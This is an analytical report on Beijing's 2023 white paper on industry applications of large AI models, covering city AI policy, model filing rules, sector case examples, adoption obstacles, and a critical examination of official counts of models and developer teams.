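# Beijing's 2023 white paper on industry applications of large AI models

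## What the white paper is and who issued it

The *Beijing White Paper on Innovative Applications of AI Industry Models (2023)* (北京市人工智能行业大模型创新应用白皮书（2023年）) surveys how organisations in Beijing were using large AI models. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (the Commission) released it on 29 November 2023 at AICC 2023, a conference on AI computing. The document carries two names because the Commission shares its administration with the Administrative Commission of Zhongguancun Science Park, the city's best-known technology district.

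This report's account of the white paper's contents is based on two published summaries, not the full text. One is a news item from the Hong Kong financial site 財華香港網, and the other is a note from the American law firm Akin, *White Paper on Innovative Application of Large Models in the AI Industry* (2023). Both give the same date, occasion and issuer. Akin expands AICC as "Artificial Intelligence Creative Community", but the Chinese item doesn't include that expansion and describes the event as an artificial intelligence computing conference.

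According to Akin, the Commission sorted its cases into six fields, from government affairs to smart cities. It examined what users needed, what developers supplied and what the projects achieved, as well as obstacles such as the shortage of computing resources. 財華香港網 reports mostly on the white paper's broader survey of large models, in which the Commission attributed 80 percent of the general-purpose models released worldwide to the United States and China, and placed the European Union, Britain, Canada and Singapore at an early, experimental stage. It also counted 122 large-model teams in Beijing, about half the national total. The news item includes no method or cut-off date for the 80 percent figure.

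A Chinese government white paper (白皮书) of this sort has no legal force. It is part survey and part promotion. The promotion is clear in the summary by 財華香港網, in which large models reshape the "production engine" of businesses through a capacity for "unlimited production". Such language is normal for the genre, and it is a reason to treat the paper's comparisons between countries and cities as those of an interested party.

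### Large models and industry models

In the Chinese title, 行业大模型 is probably the set term "industry model", meaning a large model adapted to one sector. The Commission uses the term this way elsewhere, and the paper's cases come from fields such as finance and medicine. Akin's English title includes the phrase "Large Models in the AI Industry", which could suggest a study of AI companies.

A large model (大模型) is an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, answering a question about tax and summarising a contract. In its follow-up report on industry applications from about spring 2024, *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告*, the Commission also includes the need for powerful computing resources in training as part of its definition.

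Developers usually give the size of such a model as its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, was China's first model on the scale of a trillion parameters, according to 北京日报's *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. A Moonshot representative told the newspaper that parameters are like the connections between nerve cells, and that having more of them raises the upper limit of a model's ability. A hospital or bank cannot judge from that limit whether the model knows its particular business.

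A general-purpose model is a large model not built for any one industry. The Commission explained in the follow-up report that developers train such models mainly on public literature and material from the web, so applications built on them struggle to offer much of value in specialised fields. Industry models are meant to fill that gap. To make one, a developer adapts a large model to one sector, usually with that sector's own data. The Commission added that an industry model becomes outdated unless its developer can keep updating its training data.

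Technology companies were already arguing for industry-specific models in the summer of 2023. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, Tang Daosheng, who ran Tencent's cloud business, said that general-purpose models could solve 70 to 80 percent of the problems in a hundred settings but might not fully meet a company's needs in a particular one. The newspaper 文汇报 (2023) reported his remark in an article on the shift from general-purpose to industry models. Tang's percentages are rough figures rather than measurements. As a more concrete example, the article reports that the software company Transwarp launched a model for investment research at the conference after spending three years gathering specialist financial text.

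The distinction was still in use in 2026. 央视网's *大模型练好“通用能力”学深“专业课”走进千行百业 将技术优势转化为产业发展新动能* (2026), from the website of China's state broadcaster, compares a general-purpose model to a student who can talk about every subject but still needs specialist courses before going into a factory or a hospital. Its example is the steelmaker Baosteel, which used decades of data to train an "AI furnace master". The system infers conditions inside a steelmaking furnace, where heat and pressure make direct observation hard, and adjusts the operating settings. Furnace chiefs previously judged these conditions largely from experience.

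### The Commission's paper and the Bureau's

Two Beijing authorities released AI white papers in 2023, and it is easy to credit one with the other's work. The second is the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the Bureau). On 13 February 2023, at a conference on the city's AI industry, it released 2022年北京人工智能产业发展白皮书, a white paper on the industry's development in 2022 (中国日报网, *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型*, 2023).

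The Bureau counted 1,048 core AI firms in Beijing as of October 2022, or 29 percent of the national total. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Industry Ranks First in Five Aspects Nationwide* (2023) repeats this figure. Xinhua's *Beijing's number of major AI firms exceeds 1,000* (2023) adds that the city had more than 40,000 professionals in core AI technologies, 36 smart factories and 47 digitalised workshops. These figures cover the whole AI industry, most of which had nothing to do with large models, and the count of firms dates from a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For 2023, the Bureau planned to support leading companies in building large models to match ChatGPT.

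The counts of 1,048 firms and 122 teams come from different authorities, are dated thirteen months apart, and measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a decline.

The city's annual white papers on the AI industry from 2024 and 2025 add to the confusion because they also cover the whole industry. The 2025 paper came out on 29 November, two years to the day after the Commission's. Yang (2025), in *Beijing's AI sector output expected to top $63 billion*, reported the 2025 paper's main figures as more than 2,500 AI enterprises, 183 registered large models and an expected output of more than 450 billion yuan for the year.

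Neither summary mentions the Bureau having any part in the November 2023 paper. The Commission and the Bureau do work together. A translation of a later city plan, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists both among the plan's authors, as separate bodies. In its 2024 follow-up report, the Commission thanked the Bureau among fifteen named city and district authorities. It also named the organisations that did the drafting, chiefly the Beijing Information Technology Development Center and a private research company, Beijing Aifenxi Technology. The Bureau or the same drafters may have helped with the earlier paper too, but an acknowledgement in a later report is weak evidence for that. Based on the summaries, the white paper is the Commission's alone, and neither summary names its drafters.

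### The policies of 2023

The white paper came at the end of a year in which the city had made large models a policy priority. In May 2023 the municipal government issued its AI plan for 2023–2025. The plan's official English title, *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, leaves out the final word "Hub"; CSET translates the same Chinese phrase as "sources of artificial intelligence innovation". The government said it aimed to bring the city's AI industry to the forefront and to prioritize independent innovation.

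The consultation papers are more specific. The Commission's *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, a note explaining the draft plan, lists targets for 2025 that include a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan, growing by at least 10 percent a year, and related industries worth more than a trillion yuan. It also sets out sixteen tasks covering supply, such as Chinese-made AI chips and shared computing power, and demand, such as opening "application scenarios". In Chinese policy language, these are real settings where an organisation lets developers try out their products.

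The reason for that second group appears in the Commission's draft, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, which lists four weaknesses: too little original innovation, dependence on others for some key technologies, a shortage of top talent, and fragmented commercial use. A survey of applications could help somewhat with the last of these but could do little about the other three.

Also in May, the general office of the municipal government issued a companion document, *Certain Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施). In that title, "general purpose artificial intelligence" refers to a broad field of research, not only the general-purpose models defined above. The Commission later summarised the plan as dealing with the industry around large models, including an open-source platform for algorithms and tools. It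 summarised the measures as covering research into algorithms and tools for collecting and managing training data, and promoting demonstration projects in government services, medicine, scientific research and finance.

The first results for customers to look at came within weeks, when the Commission announced ten exemplary application cases in June. Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing* (2023) publicised the cases, which covered urban management, health, scientific research, finance, "smart life" and smart city development. Their stated aim was to help industrial users work more efficiently, with better quality and at lower cost. The white paper five months later was a larger exercise of the same kind. It dropped scientific research and smart life as separate categories and added government affairs, traditional industry and cultural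 tourism.

Between the two, in July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). According to 財華香港網, the other six were the National Development and Reform Commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries responsible for education, science, industry and public security. Unlike a white paper, the measures are binding. They require a provider to complete a state filing (备案) before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public.

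A registered model is one that has completed this filing and may therefore serve the public. 黄 (2024), in *掘金超级应用AI大模型赛场激战正酣*, reported that more than 180 models in China had completed the filing, were online and could serve the public in August 2024. Registration does not rank a model's quality. It also does not cover every model a developer makes, because the filing is required only for public services and a company may build a model solely for a client's own staff.

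English-language sources can mislead here because they use "registration" for two procedures, which Chinese distinguishes as 备案 for models and 登记 for products. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) reports more than 200 registered large models and, separately, 147 registered AI product applications. By July 2026 the city had 259 filed models and 195 registered products, and officials were planning to let local service stations handle product registration on a trial basis, according to 北京发布's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026). Model filings had reached 319 by 24 September, according to 孙 and 张's *北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长* (2026).

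The filing has since also become a condition for public money. Under the Bureau's rules for "model vouchers" (北京市经济和信息化局, *模型券奖励政策申报说明*), Beijing companies, schools and hospitals can get a partial refund when they use another company's large model. The refund covers up to 50 percent of spending on a model reached over the internet, or up to 20 percent of the purchase price of one installed on the user's own machines, with a ceiling of 5 million yuan a year. In both cases the model must have a filing with the central cyberspace authority. A developer that sells only to businesses therefore has a commercial reason to file, even if it has no public service to launch.

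### Why the city wanted a survey

By late 2023, Beijing had many AI developers but not enough customers who knew what to ask them for. The white paper's format suits that problem. It presents cases as need, solution and result, so a hospital manager or bank executive can judge whether a case resembles their own situation and see which company did the work.

This is partly an inference from the format, but the Commission wrote in a follow-up report soon afterwards that the aim was to spread awareness of the value of large models and to connect supply with demand. It based that report on its earlier work and on a competition it had organised with other authorities. The competition's six tracks largely repeat the white paper's six fields. In the first round, companies entered applications of their own choosing. In the second, prospective users set the problems and in most cases supplied data.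 The Capital Library, for instance, wanted a system to answer readers' questions and recommend books, and gave entrants anonymised lending records.

The report also shows why it was useful for the government to introduce buyers to developers. Buyers differed greatly in technical ability. Those with strong technical departments tended to buy a general-purpose model and adapt it themselves, weaker ones paid a developer to adapt it to their data, and the weakest wanted a finished, ready-to-use application. The Commission found that some traditional manufacturers had no clear idea of what large models could do, and some were adopting them only to avoid falling behind competitors.

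## Applications in six sectors and the obstacles reported

In the white paper, the Commission sorted its application cases into government affairs, finance, medical care, traditional industry, cultural tourism and smart cities. Akin does not describe any individual case, and the published summaries do not show who the users and developers were or what results they reported. It is also unclear whether the Commission reused any of the ten cases it publicised in June 2023.

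The closest detailed evidence is in a follow-up report that the same issuer published a few months later, in about spring 2024, and in the competition behind that report. The examples below come from the report, and none is known to be a case from the white paper.

### What a published case can show

One example in the Commission's follow-up report fits the white paper's scheme of need, solution and outcome. An unnamed bank had to check its advertising for wealth-management products against consumer-protection rules, but staff at its lower levels were not skilled enough to do this well. The bank connected a large model to its review platform to draft review comments and suggest good examples of similar material, both of which a human reviewer uses. The Commission wrote that reviews became much faster and more accurate, but it gave no figures and did not say who had measured the gains.

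A case like this is evidence that a bank tried the use and that someone was pleased with it, but not of how many other banks do the same or whether the savings covered the cost. Organisers of a showcase also look for successes, so they are unlikely to include projects that companies dropped. The white paper's cases have the same limits, since the Commission chose them too.

### What users wanted in each field

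Prospective users set the competition's second-round tasks, which are better evidence of demand than of results. The Commission described the entrants' methods but did not say which company used each one, and it published no scores. Its list of winners includes Alibaba Cloud, SenseTime and the financial technology company Du Xiaoman. Two Beijing AI companies, RealAI (瑞莱智慧) and Wenge (中科闻歌), appear on it twice.

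**Government services.** The city's administration for government services and data asked entrants for a system that could answer questions from people and businesses applying for official services, and identify the exact service each of them needed. Entrants trained and tested their systems on the official guides to each procedure. The administration also wanted policy documents split into labelled clauses, so that officials drafting a new policy could question the system about existing ones. Finally, it asked for a shared knowledge base, built from the records of bodies such as the housing fund and the traffic police, that other government applications could use.

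Some entrants had the system ask follow-up questions before answering. Others put the model on an all-in-one machine, a server with the model and application preinstalled, so that sensitive data could stay inside a department.

Many developers avoided government work because, according to the Commission, projects took a long time, demanded high accuracy and earned little. The companies that remained were mostly leading model developers looking for a showcase and government IT suppliers adding large models to systems they had already built.

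The situation was similar nationally. CAICT (2023), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, counted at least 56 suppliers that had deployed large-model products in government, 15 of them with registered products, but still described government use as at an "initial exploratory stage". Use can therefore be very limited even when there are many suppliers. CAICT's assessment is a useful outside check, but not a fully independent one, because the Commission later thanked the academy for supporting the 2024 report.

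**Finance.** Bank of Beijing wanted help with internal audits. The system had to find and quote the rules relevant to each item being checked, and draft a plan listing what to examine and how. The bank supplied its own rules, regulators' policies and a record of past problems, but entrants had to use local machines to run their models on this material.

Beijing Capital Financing Guarantee (北京首创融资担保), a loan guarantee company, wanted drafts of risk reports and client proposals, including an estimated loan amount and fee rate. The Commission warned that a model without alignment, meaning additional training for the industry's requirements, could make calculation errors and write in an unsuitable style. Entrants that used alignment did better in the competition. The Commission thought finance had strong commercial demand because faster work brings a high return and institutions are often willing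 to pay for it.

**Medicine.** Two hospitals set tasks with different requirements. Peking Union Medical College Hospital wanted an intensive care system that could answer questions about the medical literature, pass specialist examinations and help with diagnosis. Because a doctor would make the final judgement, the system was meant to suggest as many plausible causes as possible. Entrants could take away the training material, which included guidelines, examination questions and sample admission records but no clinical information about patients.

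Beijing Friendship Hospital wanted a system for difficult liver disease in which doctors and AI agents would debate a diagnosis over several rounds. An agent here is a program built on a large model that can plan steps and use tools. Accuracy and an explanation for each conclusion mattered more than a long list of possibilities. The hospital provided electronic records, laboratory results and abdominal scan reports, all with identifying details removed, and kept them on its own premises.

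Some entrants combined several agents with ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning about a problem and taking an action, such as looking something up. The Commission said this improved diagnostic accuracy and won the approval of medical experts, but it gave no error rate and no comparison with doctors working alone. It also said testing was difficult because too few cases had a reliable correct answer and it was hard to tell how much damage a small amount of wrong training data had done.

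**Traditional industry.** The competition's "industrial upgrading" track had two tasks, both from service companies. Zhongdu Logistics wanted to analyse and predict its costs from route expenses, ledgers and operating records. A Beijing subsidiary of the telecoms operator China Unicom wanted a system to answer questions about its products and services. Entrants often paired a large model with specialised ones, because a system that explains a cost report well may still be poor at calculating next year's costs.

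For manufacturing, the Commission described in general terms carmakers' plans to use large models for in-car voice assistants, data labelling for self-driving systems, equipment maintenance and customer service. It reported that industrial upgrading accounted for the largest share of the money in public tenders for large-model projects, followed by finance, and that state-owned enterprises led in both. These enterprises had management backing, data and computing equipment that many other companies lacked. Tender values are firmer evidence than selected cases because buyers have committed budgets, but they exclude private contracts and do not show whether the systems worked.

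**Culture and tourism.** The two classifications differ most in this sector. The competition's track covered culture and education and had no tourism task. The Capital Library requested a digital librarian, and a Beijing secondary school wanted to analyse the behaviour of teachers and pupils in classroom recordings. The Beijing Research Institute of Sports Science wanted diet and training advice for individual athletes based on their blood tests and body measurements.

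In the library task, much depended on understanding vague questions. Entrants had the model rewrite or expand the reader's wording, then ran several searches at once for different possible meanings. The Commission expected the fastest adoption in entertainment, such as film, short video and live-streamed gaming, where mistakes mattered less and regulation was relatively loose. Schools were a harder market because they had little tolerance for bias and there was no common standard for which models could be used in classrooms.

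**Smart cities.** The Commission discussed traffic lights and air-quality sensors as possible uses, but the competition's three tasks were about information. One was to detect forged video, images and audio of people. Another was to write reports on topics attracting public attention, with figures for the amount of media coverage. The third was to build an automated "red team", a model that generates large numbers of prompts to find out when another model will produce discriminatory or otherwise harmful content.

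For the forgery task, entrants had to clean the training data and compare different kinds of evidence, such as whether the sound in a video matched the picture. A city government needs this kind of work, but that need is little evidence of whether large models were already helping to run Beijing's streets.

### Mostly minor uses, mostly for staff

The Commission listed typical uses in 2023 for each field:

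| Field | Typical uses in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Government | Answering questions, generating documents |
| Finance | Customer service, pre-sales assistance |
| Industrial upgrading | Answering questions, completing computer code |
| Medicine | Writing medical paperwork, answering medical questions |
| Culture and education | Polishing text, correcting errors |
| Smart cities | Public-safety monitoring, reports on city operations |

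The white paper classed most of these uses as peripheral. They were not part of an organisation's core production or operations, and their users were employees rather than the public or outside customers. One telecoms operator, for example, built a customer-service model and had its own employees test it before a planned commercial rollout across the group.

This makes the white paper's list of six fields look less impressive. Drafting hospital paperwork and diagnosing liver disease both count as medical applications. The Commission was promoting large models and had little reason to play down their progress, so its admission deserves some weight, but it is a general judgement without a published count behind it. The white paper draws on a survey of model companies and consultations with academics, and does not mention a survey of users at large.

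The Commission expected large models to move into core work the following year. It based this forecast on users' plans to spend more and on technical improvements, particularly agents and models that handle images and sound as well as text.

### The obstacles

Akin names only one of the white paper's obstacles, the shortage of computing resources. In its follow-up report, the Commission again put computing power first. Neither public facilities nor companies' own equipment could fully meet demand. Part of the problem was that training a large model requires a large cluster of processors working together, but much of the available capacity was scattered across smaller sites.

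The need to keep data private made the shortage worse. A hospital that cannot let patient records leave the building has to run the model on site, so it must buy or rent equipment and pay people to maintain it. Banks had the same difficulty. Organisations with strong technical departments could use their own computing centres, while somewhat weaker ones often chose all-in-one machines. The weakest tended to use a public cloud service, which is cheaper to start with but requires sending data elsewhere. The Commission cited Samsung, whose semiconductor staff had entered equipment measurements and the contents of internal meetings into ChatGPT. Developers also worried that a model installed on a customer's machines might be copied.

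Large models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations, a problem that more processors would not solve. The Commission considered this the key obstacle in fields such as government, finance and medicine. If a public service gives someone the wrong answer about an application, an official has to explain the mistake, and the risk is greater when the answer concerns an approval or law enforcement. The Commission therefore did not expect large models to answer the public's questions about government services accurately in the short term. It recommended that officials use the models first, because they could check the sources before relying on an answer.

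Regulation added further conditions in finance, medicine and education. Some customers required developers to adapt the model on site so that no data left the organisation. In finance, the Commission proposed a "regulatory sandbox", which would let institutions test a technology under set conditions while regulators work out suitable rules. Copyright was also unresolved, because training data may include protected works, and there are so many works and owners that getting permission for each in advance would be almost impossible.

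These obstacles help explain why staff were the main users. An employee can notice a wrong answer, and a tool for employees can run on an organisation's own machines. The shortage of computing power, the one obstacle known from the white paper's summary, is only part of the explanation.

### Looking up the answer first

Entrants in the government and finance tracks often tried to reduce false answers with retrieval-augmented generation (检索增强生成), or RAG, which connects the model to an external knowledge base. An organisation first fills the knowledge base with its rules, guides or other documents. When someone asks a question, the system finds relevant passages there and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

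This technique suits an audit department or a government help desk because the organisation can add a new rule without retraining the model, and the system can show the passage its answer is based on. The Commission found it practical in government and clearly effective in finance.

However, maintaining the store takes staff time, and over time it can fill with duplicate and outdated entries. For example, if the conditions for withdrawing money from a housing fund change and the old guide stays in the store, the search may find that guide, and the model will then give a wrong answer backed by a genuine official document. The Commission also thought that external knowledge bases and carefully written prompts restricted a model's general abilities to some extent, and that they reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it.

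Some entrants had the large model itself analyse and store the knowledge. The Commission said this could be less accurate in the short run, again because of hallucination, but expected it to work better as the underlying models improved. The competition did not test this forecast over time.

### Later spread in Beijing

In July 2024 the city set targets of 100 excellent industry-model products and 1,000 successful cases by the end of 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Launch 100 Excellent Industry-Specific LLM Products Next Year* (2024). In January 2026, Beijing Municipal Government reported that 80 of the city's registered models were industry models, in fields including government affairs, culture, tourism and manufacturing. This figure does not show whether the city met its target of 100 products, because models for a company's internal use need no filing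 and a filed model is not necessarily an excellent product. According to the same announcement, Beijing's key AI companies had served more than 30,000 institutions nationwide, but this total does not distinguish brief trials from daily use.

In October 2026, 孙 and 张 reported that industry models for government services and biomedicine had gone into use in Beijing. They did not say whether the government models answered the public directly or only helped officials.

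In July 2026 the economic development zone at Yizhuang in south-east Beijing (北京经济技术开发区) invited developers of industry models to apply for grants of 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million yuan. Applicants must have market orders and submit proof of use such as purchase contracts, invoices or delivery confirmations, which is better evidence than a description of a successful project.

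## What the count of 122 teams measures and how it was reported

The figure of 122 comes from a summary by Finet (財華香港網), which says Beijing now has 122 large-model innovation teams ("現已擁有大模型創新團隊122家"), more than anywhere else in China and about half the national total. In the same sentence, Finet credits Beijing with the country's best foundation for AI innovation, densest pool of talent and strongest research, so the count is used to support a claim of leadership.

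Finet does not list the teams or explain how the Commission counted them. It also gives no national total, minimum model size or cut-off date. Akin's English note on the white paper omits the count of 122.

### What counts as a team

Judging by the Chinese wording, a "team" is most likely an organisation that develops large models. The count uses the measure word 家, which is for companies and institutions, whereas Chinese writers usually count models with 款 or 个. The Commission kept to this usage in its 2024 follow-up report, with 款 for registered models and 家 for companies. In that report it also urged the city's "large-model teams" (大模型团队) to find industries where they had an advantage in data, which is advice for developers rather than software. Neither summary of the white paper defines "team", so this is an inference from the Commission's language.

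On this reading, a company counts as one team however many models it has. A Beijing company that has released a chatbot model, an image model and a model for hospitals adds one to the number of teams and three to the number of models. A laboratory still working on its first model could also count as a team.

It is harder to tell whether companies with offices in several cities count as Beijing teams. SenseTime appears among the winners of the Commission's competition through a Beijing subsidiary, 北京市商汤科技开发有限公司. Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company is based in Hangzhou, appears under a name that does not mention Beijing. If the Commission counted companies by place of registration, SenseTime's subsidiary would be a Beijing team and Alibaba Cloud probably would not. If it counted any company with developers in the city, both might qualify.

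The choice affects the claim of "about half" more than it affects the 122. If Beijing counted local branches of outside companies but the national total counted each company only once, under its head office, Beijing's share would look too large. If the national total was instead the sum of many cities' counts, which included branches of the same companies, it would contain duplicates and Beijing's share would look too small.

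Joint projects raise a similar problem, though probably a small one. *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China's R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows* (Zhang, 2023) says that only a few Chinese models came from partnerships between universities and businesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, seems to divide joint work between countries, since its running total for China includes values such as 106.33 and 106.67. A count of whole teams can't divide joint work this way.

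It is also unclear whether a company that only adapts someone else's model counts as a team. In the follow-up report, the Commission distinguished the makers of foundation models, such as Baidu, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, from companies that apply the technology to particular industries, such as RealAI and Wenge. It also thanked the roughly one hundred large-model technology companies it had surveyed in the city. That number is close to 122, which suggests that the count included both kinds of company, but the Commission did not connect the two figures.

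The count probably did not come from the register of approved models. MERICS, in *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, reports that the first batch of eight approved models dates from August 2023 and that a later national list had 117. Even that national list was shorter than the Commission's count of 122 teams in Beijing.

### What "about half" implies

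China had 244 teams if the 122 were exactly half of the total, but "about half" could mean anything from 45 to 55 percent, which would put the total between about 222 and 271.

One official number from the time falls inside this range. China had launched 238 large models as of October 2023, according to Xinhua's *AI-driven large models showcase great application potential* (2024), and 122 is 51 percent of 238. However, Xinhua counted models rather than teams. If there were some 244 teams and 238 models, the average team would have launched about one, so few companies could have launched several unless many other teams had launched none. Officials may also have used "team" and "model" loosely, or the two counts may have had different size limits.

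The best check on Beijing's share is the *China Large AI Model Map Research Report* (中国人工智能大模型地图研究报告), which uses clearer terms. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry, released it with a ministry research centre on 28 May 2023. According to Cheng (2023), in *China making headway in large-scale AI models*, the institute counted models with more than a billion parameters and found at least 79 in China, 38 of them from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong. Beijing's share was therefore 48 percent.

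The researchers worked from public information, as 谷业凯 (2023) reported in *人工智能大模型蓬勃发展* in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*. 中国日报网's bilingual report on the study (2023) adds the usual Chinese caution that the statistics were incomplete (据不完全统计). The count could easily miss models that companies built for their own use and did not announce.

A threshold of one billion parameters was low even then. ChatGLM-6B, a Tsinghua University model that Zhang names among the most influential open-source ones, has about six billion. The May study makes it plausible that about half of China's large-model work was in Beijing. It cannot confirm the count of 122 teams, and there is no evidence that the Commission used the same threshold six months later.

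### How the press reported Beijing's share

Before the white paper came out, newspapers had reported at least twice that Beijing had half of China's large models, though their counts differed. Zhang reported that the May study found 28 models from Beijing, while Cheng reported 38. Both gave 20 for Guangdong. Beijing Municipal Government, citing the newspaper *Beijing Youth Daily*, also gave 38 and described it as nearly half of 79. Since 28 would be only 35 percent, Zhang's figure is almost certainly an error.

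Zhang also called the models "large language models", which is too narrow. Language models work mainly with text, but the total in the same article includes computer vision and speech models. The Chinese term 大模型 covers all of these. Cheng's translation, "large-scale artificial intelligence models", is closer. Cheng also gives the billion-parameter limit, which Zhang omits.

The *South China Morning Post* reported a slightly higher figure in mid-2023. Ben Jiang's *Beijing now home to half of China-developed AI models* says that Beijing had 40 of the roughly 80 large language models launched in China. It attributes the number to Jiang Guangzhi, the director of the Bureau, through a Chinese financial newspaper, and doesn't mention a study or a size limit. The total is close to the ministry institute's 79, so the director may have been rounding the same data, perhaps with a model or two added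 since May.

The Commission's claim in November was similar but counted teams instead of models. The 122 might include developers with no finished model, so it isn't evidence that Beijing had tripled its output of models from 40 in a few months. A reader who remembered the newspaper headline could easily draw that conclusion by mistaking the 122 for a number of models. Output may still have tripled, given that the reported national total rose from 79 to 238 between May and October.

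### The 80 percent claim

In the white paper, the Commission also said that the United States and China account for 80 percent of the world's general-purpose models (通用大模型). That figure is a share of models and is unrelated to the count of 122 teams. It probably did not originate with the Commission.

Zhao Zhiyun, the head of the ministry's institute, had given the same share six months earlier, when presenting the May study at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. Global Times and Zhang both attribute the figure to Zhao. Lin (2023), writing for the technology site TMTPost, attributes it to the study itself and gives the most precise account, including both the cut-off date of 28 May and the billion-parameter limit for the Chinese models.

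| Source | Combined share | Noun used | Origin given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | More than 80 percent | "big models" | Zhao Zhiyun, May 2023 |
| Cheng | 80 percent | "large-scale AI models" | Zhao Zhiyun, May 2023 |
| Lin | Over 80 percent | "large models" | The May 2023 study |
| Global Times | More than 80 percent | "large models" | Zhao Zhiyun, May 2023 |
| Finet | 80 percent | 通用大模型 (general-purpose models) | The white paper |

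In May, Zhao spoke of large models in general, and the institute's study included specialised ones for drug development, remote sensing and weather. In November, the Commission gave the same number for general-purpose models only. It may have made a new count of this smaller group and got the same result, but it seems more likely that it reused Zhao's figure and changed the description. Without the white paper's own notes, this is a guess.

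A share from May would also have been about six months old by late November. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) cites a count by CCID Consulting that Chinese companies, universities and institutes launched 64 large language models between January and July 2023, or 67 percent of the world's new ones. That implies only about 96 new models worldwide in seven months, so a few dozen more in either country could shift the percentages noticeably. TMTPost's *A Brief Competitive Landscape Analysis of Chinese AI Big Models* (2023), from July, puts the two countries' combined share at nearly 90 percent.

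CCID's numbers are hard to reconcile with the institute's. CCID counted about 130 Chinese models from 2019 to July 2023, about 66 of them from before 2023. If the institute had used the same definition, its total of 79 at the end of May would mean that China launched only about 13 models in the first five months of the year and about 51 in the next two. A simpler explanation is that the two bodies counted different things.

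The combined share also does not show the gap between the two countries. In May, Zhao said that the United States had ranked first in recent years and that China needed to catch up, while Finet's summary of the white paper presents the two together as leaders of the technology. Both versions count the models released, regardless of their quality or how widely they are used.

### Other counts, and why they do not form a series

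Officials and journalists have continued to publish totals since 2023. The main ones, with the white paper's count among them, are as follows.

| Date | Number | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 79 | Models released in China, over 1 billion parameters | Cheng |
| May 2023 | 38 (28 in one report) | Models from Beijing, same study | Cheng; Zhang |
| Mid-2023 | 40 of about 80 | Language models launched, Beijing's part of the national total | Ben Jiang |
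| July 2023 | About 130 | Language models launched in China since 2019 | Caixin |
| October 2023 | 238 | Models launched in China | Xinhua |
| November 2023 | 122 | Large-model teams in Beijing | Finet |
| August 2024 | More than 180 | Registered models in China | 黄 |
| July 2025 | 1,509 | Models released in China | China Daily |
| November 2025 | 183 | Registered models in Beijing | Yang |
| January 2026 | Over 200 | Registered models in Beijing, 30 percent of the national total | Beijing Municipal Government |
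| July 2026 | 259 | Registered models in Beijing | 北京发布 |
| 24 September 2026 | 319 | Registered models in Beijing | 孙 and 张 |

Only the last four Beijing rows, from 183 to 319, measure roughly the same thing. The city added about 60 registered models between the July and September reports. These totals do not show whether the city's share of the national total rose or fell after January.

The most striking increase in the table, from 238 models in October 2023 to 1,509 in July 2025, is also the hardest to interpret. A total of releases can only grow, because it still includes models that their developers have replaced or abandoned. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) takes the later number from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where the worldwide total was given as 3,755, which makes China's share 40 percent.

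Counts also depend heavily on size limits. By early March 2025, Epoch AI had counted 122 large-scale models from China, which coincidentally matches the white paper's number of Beijing teams. Less than five months later, the conference's total for China was twelve times as large. Growth cannot explain most of that difference, so the conference must have included many models that Epoch AI left out.

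Registered models are another separate group, because many released models don't need to be registered. If Beijing's 200 or so registered models were 30 percent of the national total in January 2026, China had roughly 670 registered models, fewer than half of the 1,509 models it had reportedly released by the previous July. Dividing Beijing's registered models by all the models released in China would give 13 percent, which is not Beijing's share of either group.

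"The register" can mean several things because it contains several datasets for different types of service. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025, about nine times the national total that Beijing's percentage implies. The different datasets probably explain most of the gap. Filings have an advantage over the count of 122 teams, which is only a total, because researchers can go through the individual records. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Trivium China recommended the data for this reason to investors and analysts trying to understand what Chinese companies are building.

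Regulators can also affect the number of registered models. In late 2023, Caixin reported that some provinces had set quotas on approvals because so many developers were applying. A province with a strict quota could have many developers and few registered models. One industry source told Caixin that regulators would not approve many more models, but Beijing's later totals show that they did.

### From half to 30 percent

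The white paper puts Beijing's share of China's large-model developers at about half, while the city's January 2026 announcement puts its share of registered models at 30 percent. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that companies closed or left Beijing. If Beijing had 100 developers with one registered model each, and the rest of China had 100 developers with 233 registered models between them, Beijing would have half of the developers and 30 percent of the models.

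Comparing models with models is fairer, though still imperfect. Beijing had 48 percent of the released models in the May 2023 study and 30 percent of the registered ones in January 2026. Some of this drop may be real. Large-model development was new in 2023, with teams in only 14 provinces, and other places have probably begun to catch up. Beijing's number of models can still have grown rapidly, because the total is much larger, and the city still had more registered models than any other, as its mayor, Yin Yong, said in Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026).

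Beijing's share is larger if registered applications are counted along with models. In January 2026, its models and its 147 registered AI applications together made up 35 percent of the national total. Its share of the applications alone must have been higher, between 40 and 50 percent depending on how the city rounded its percentages.

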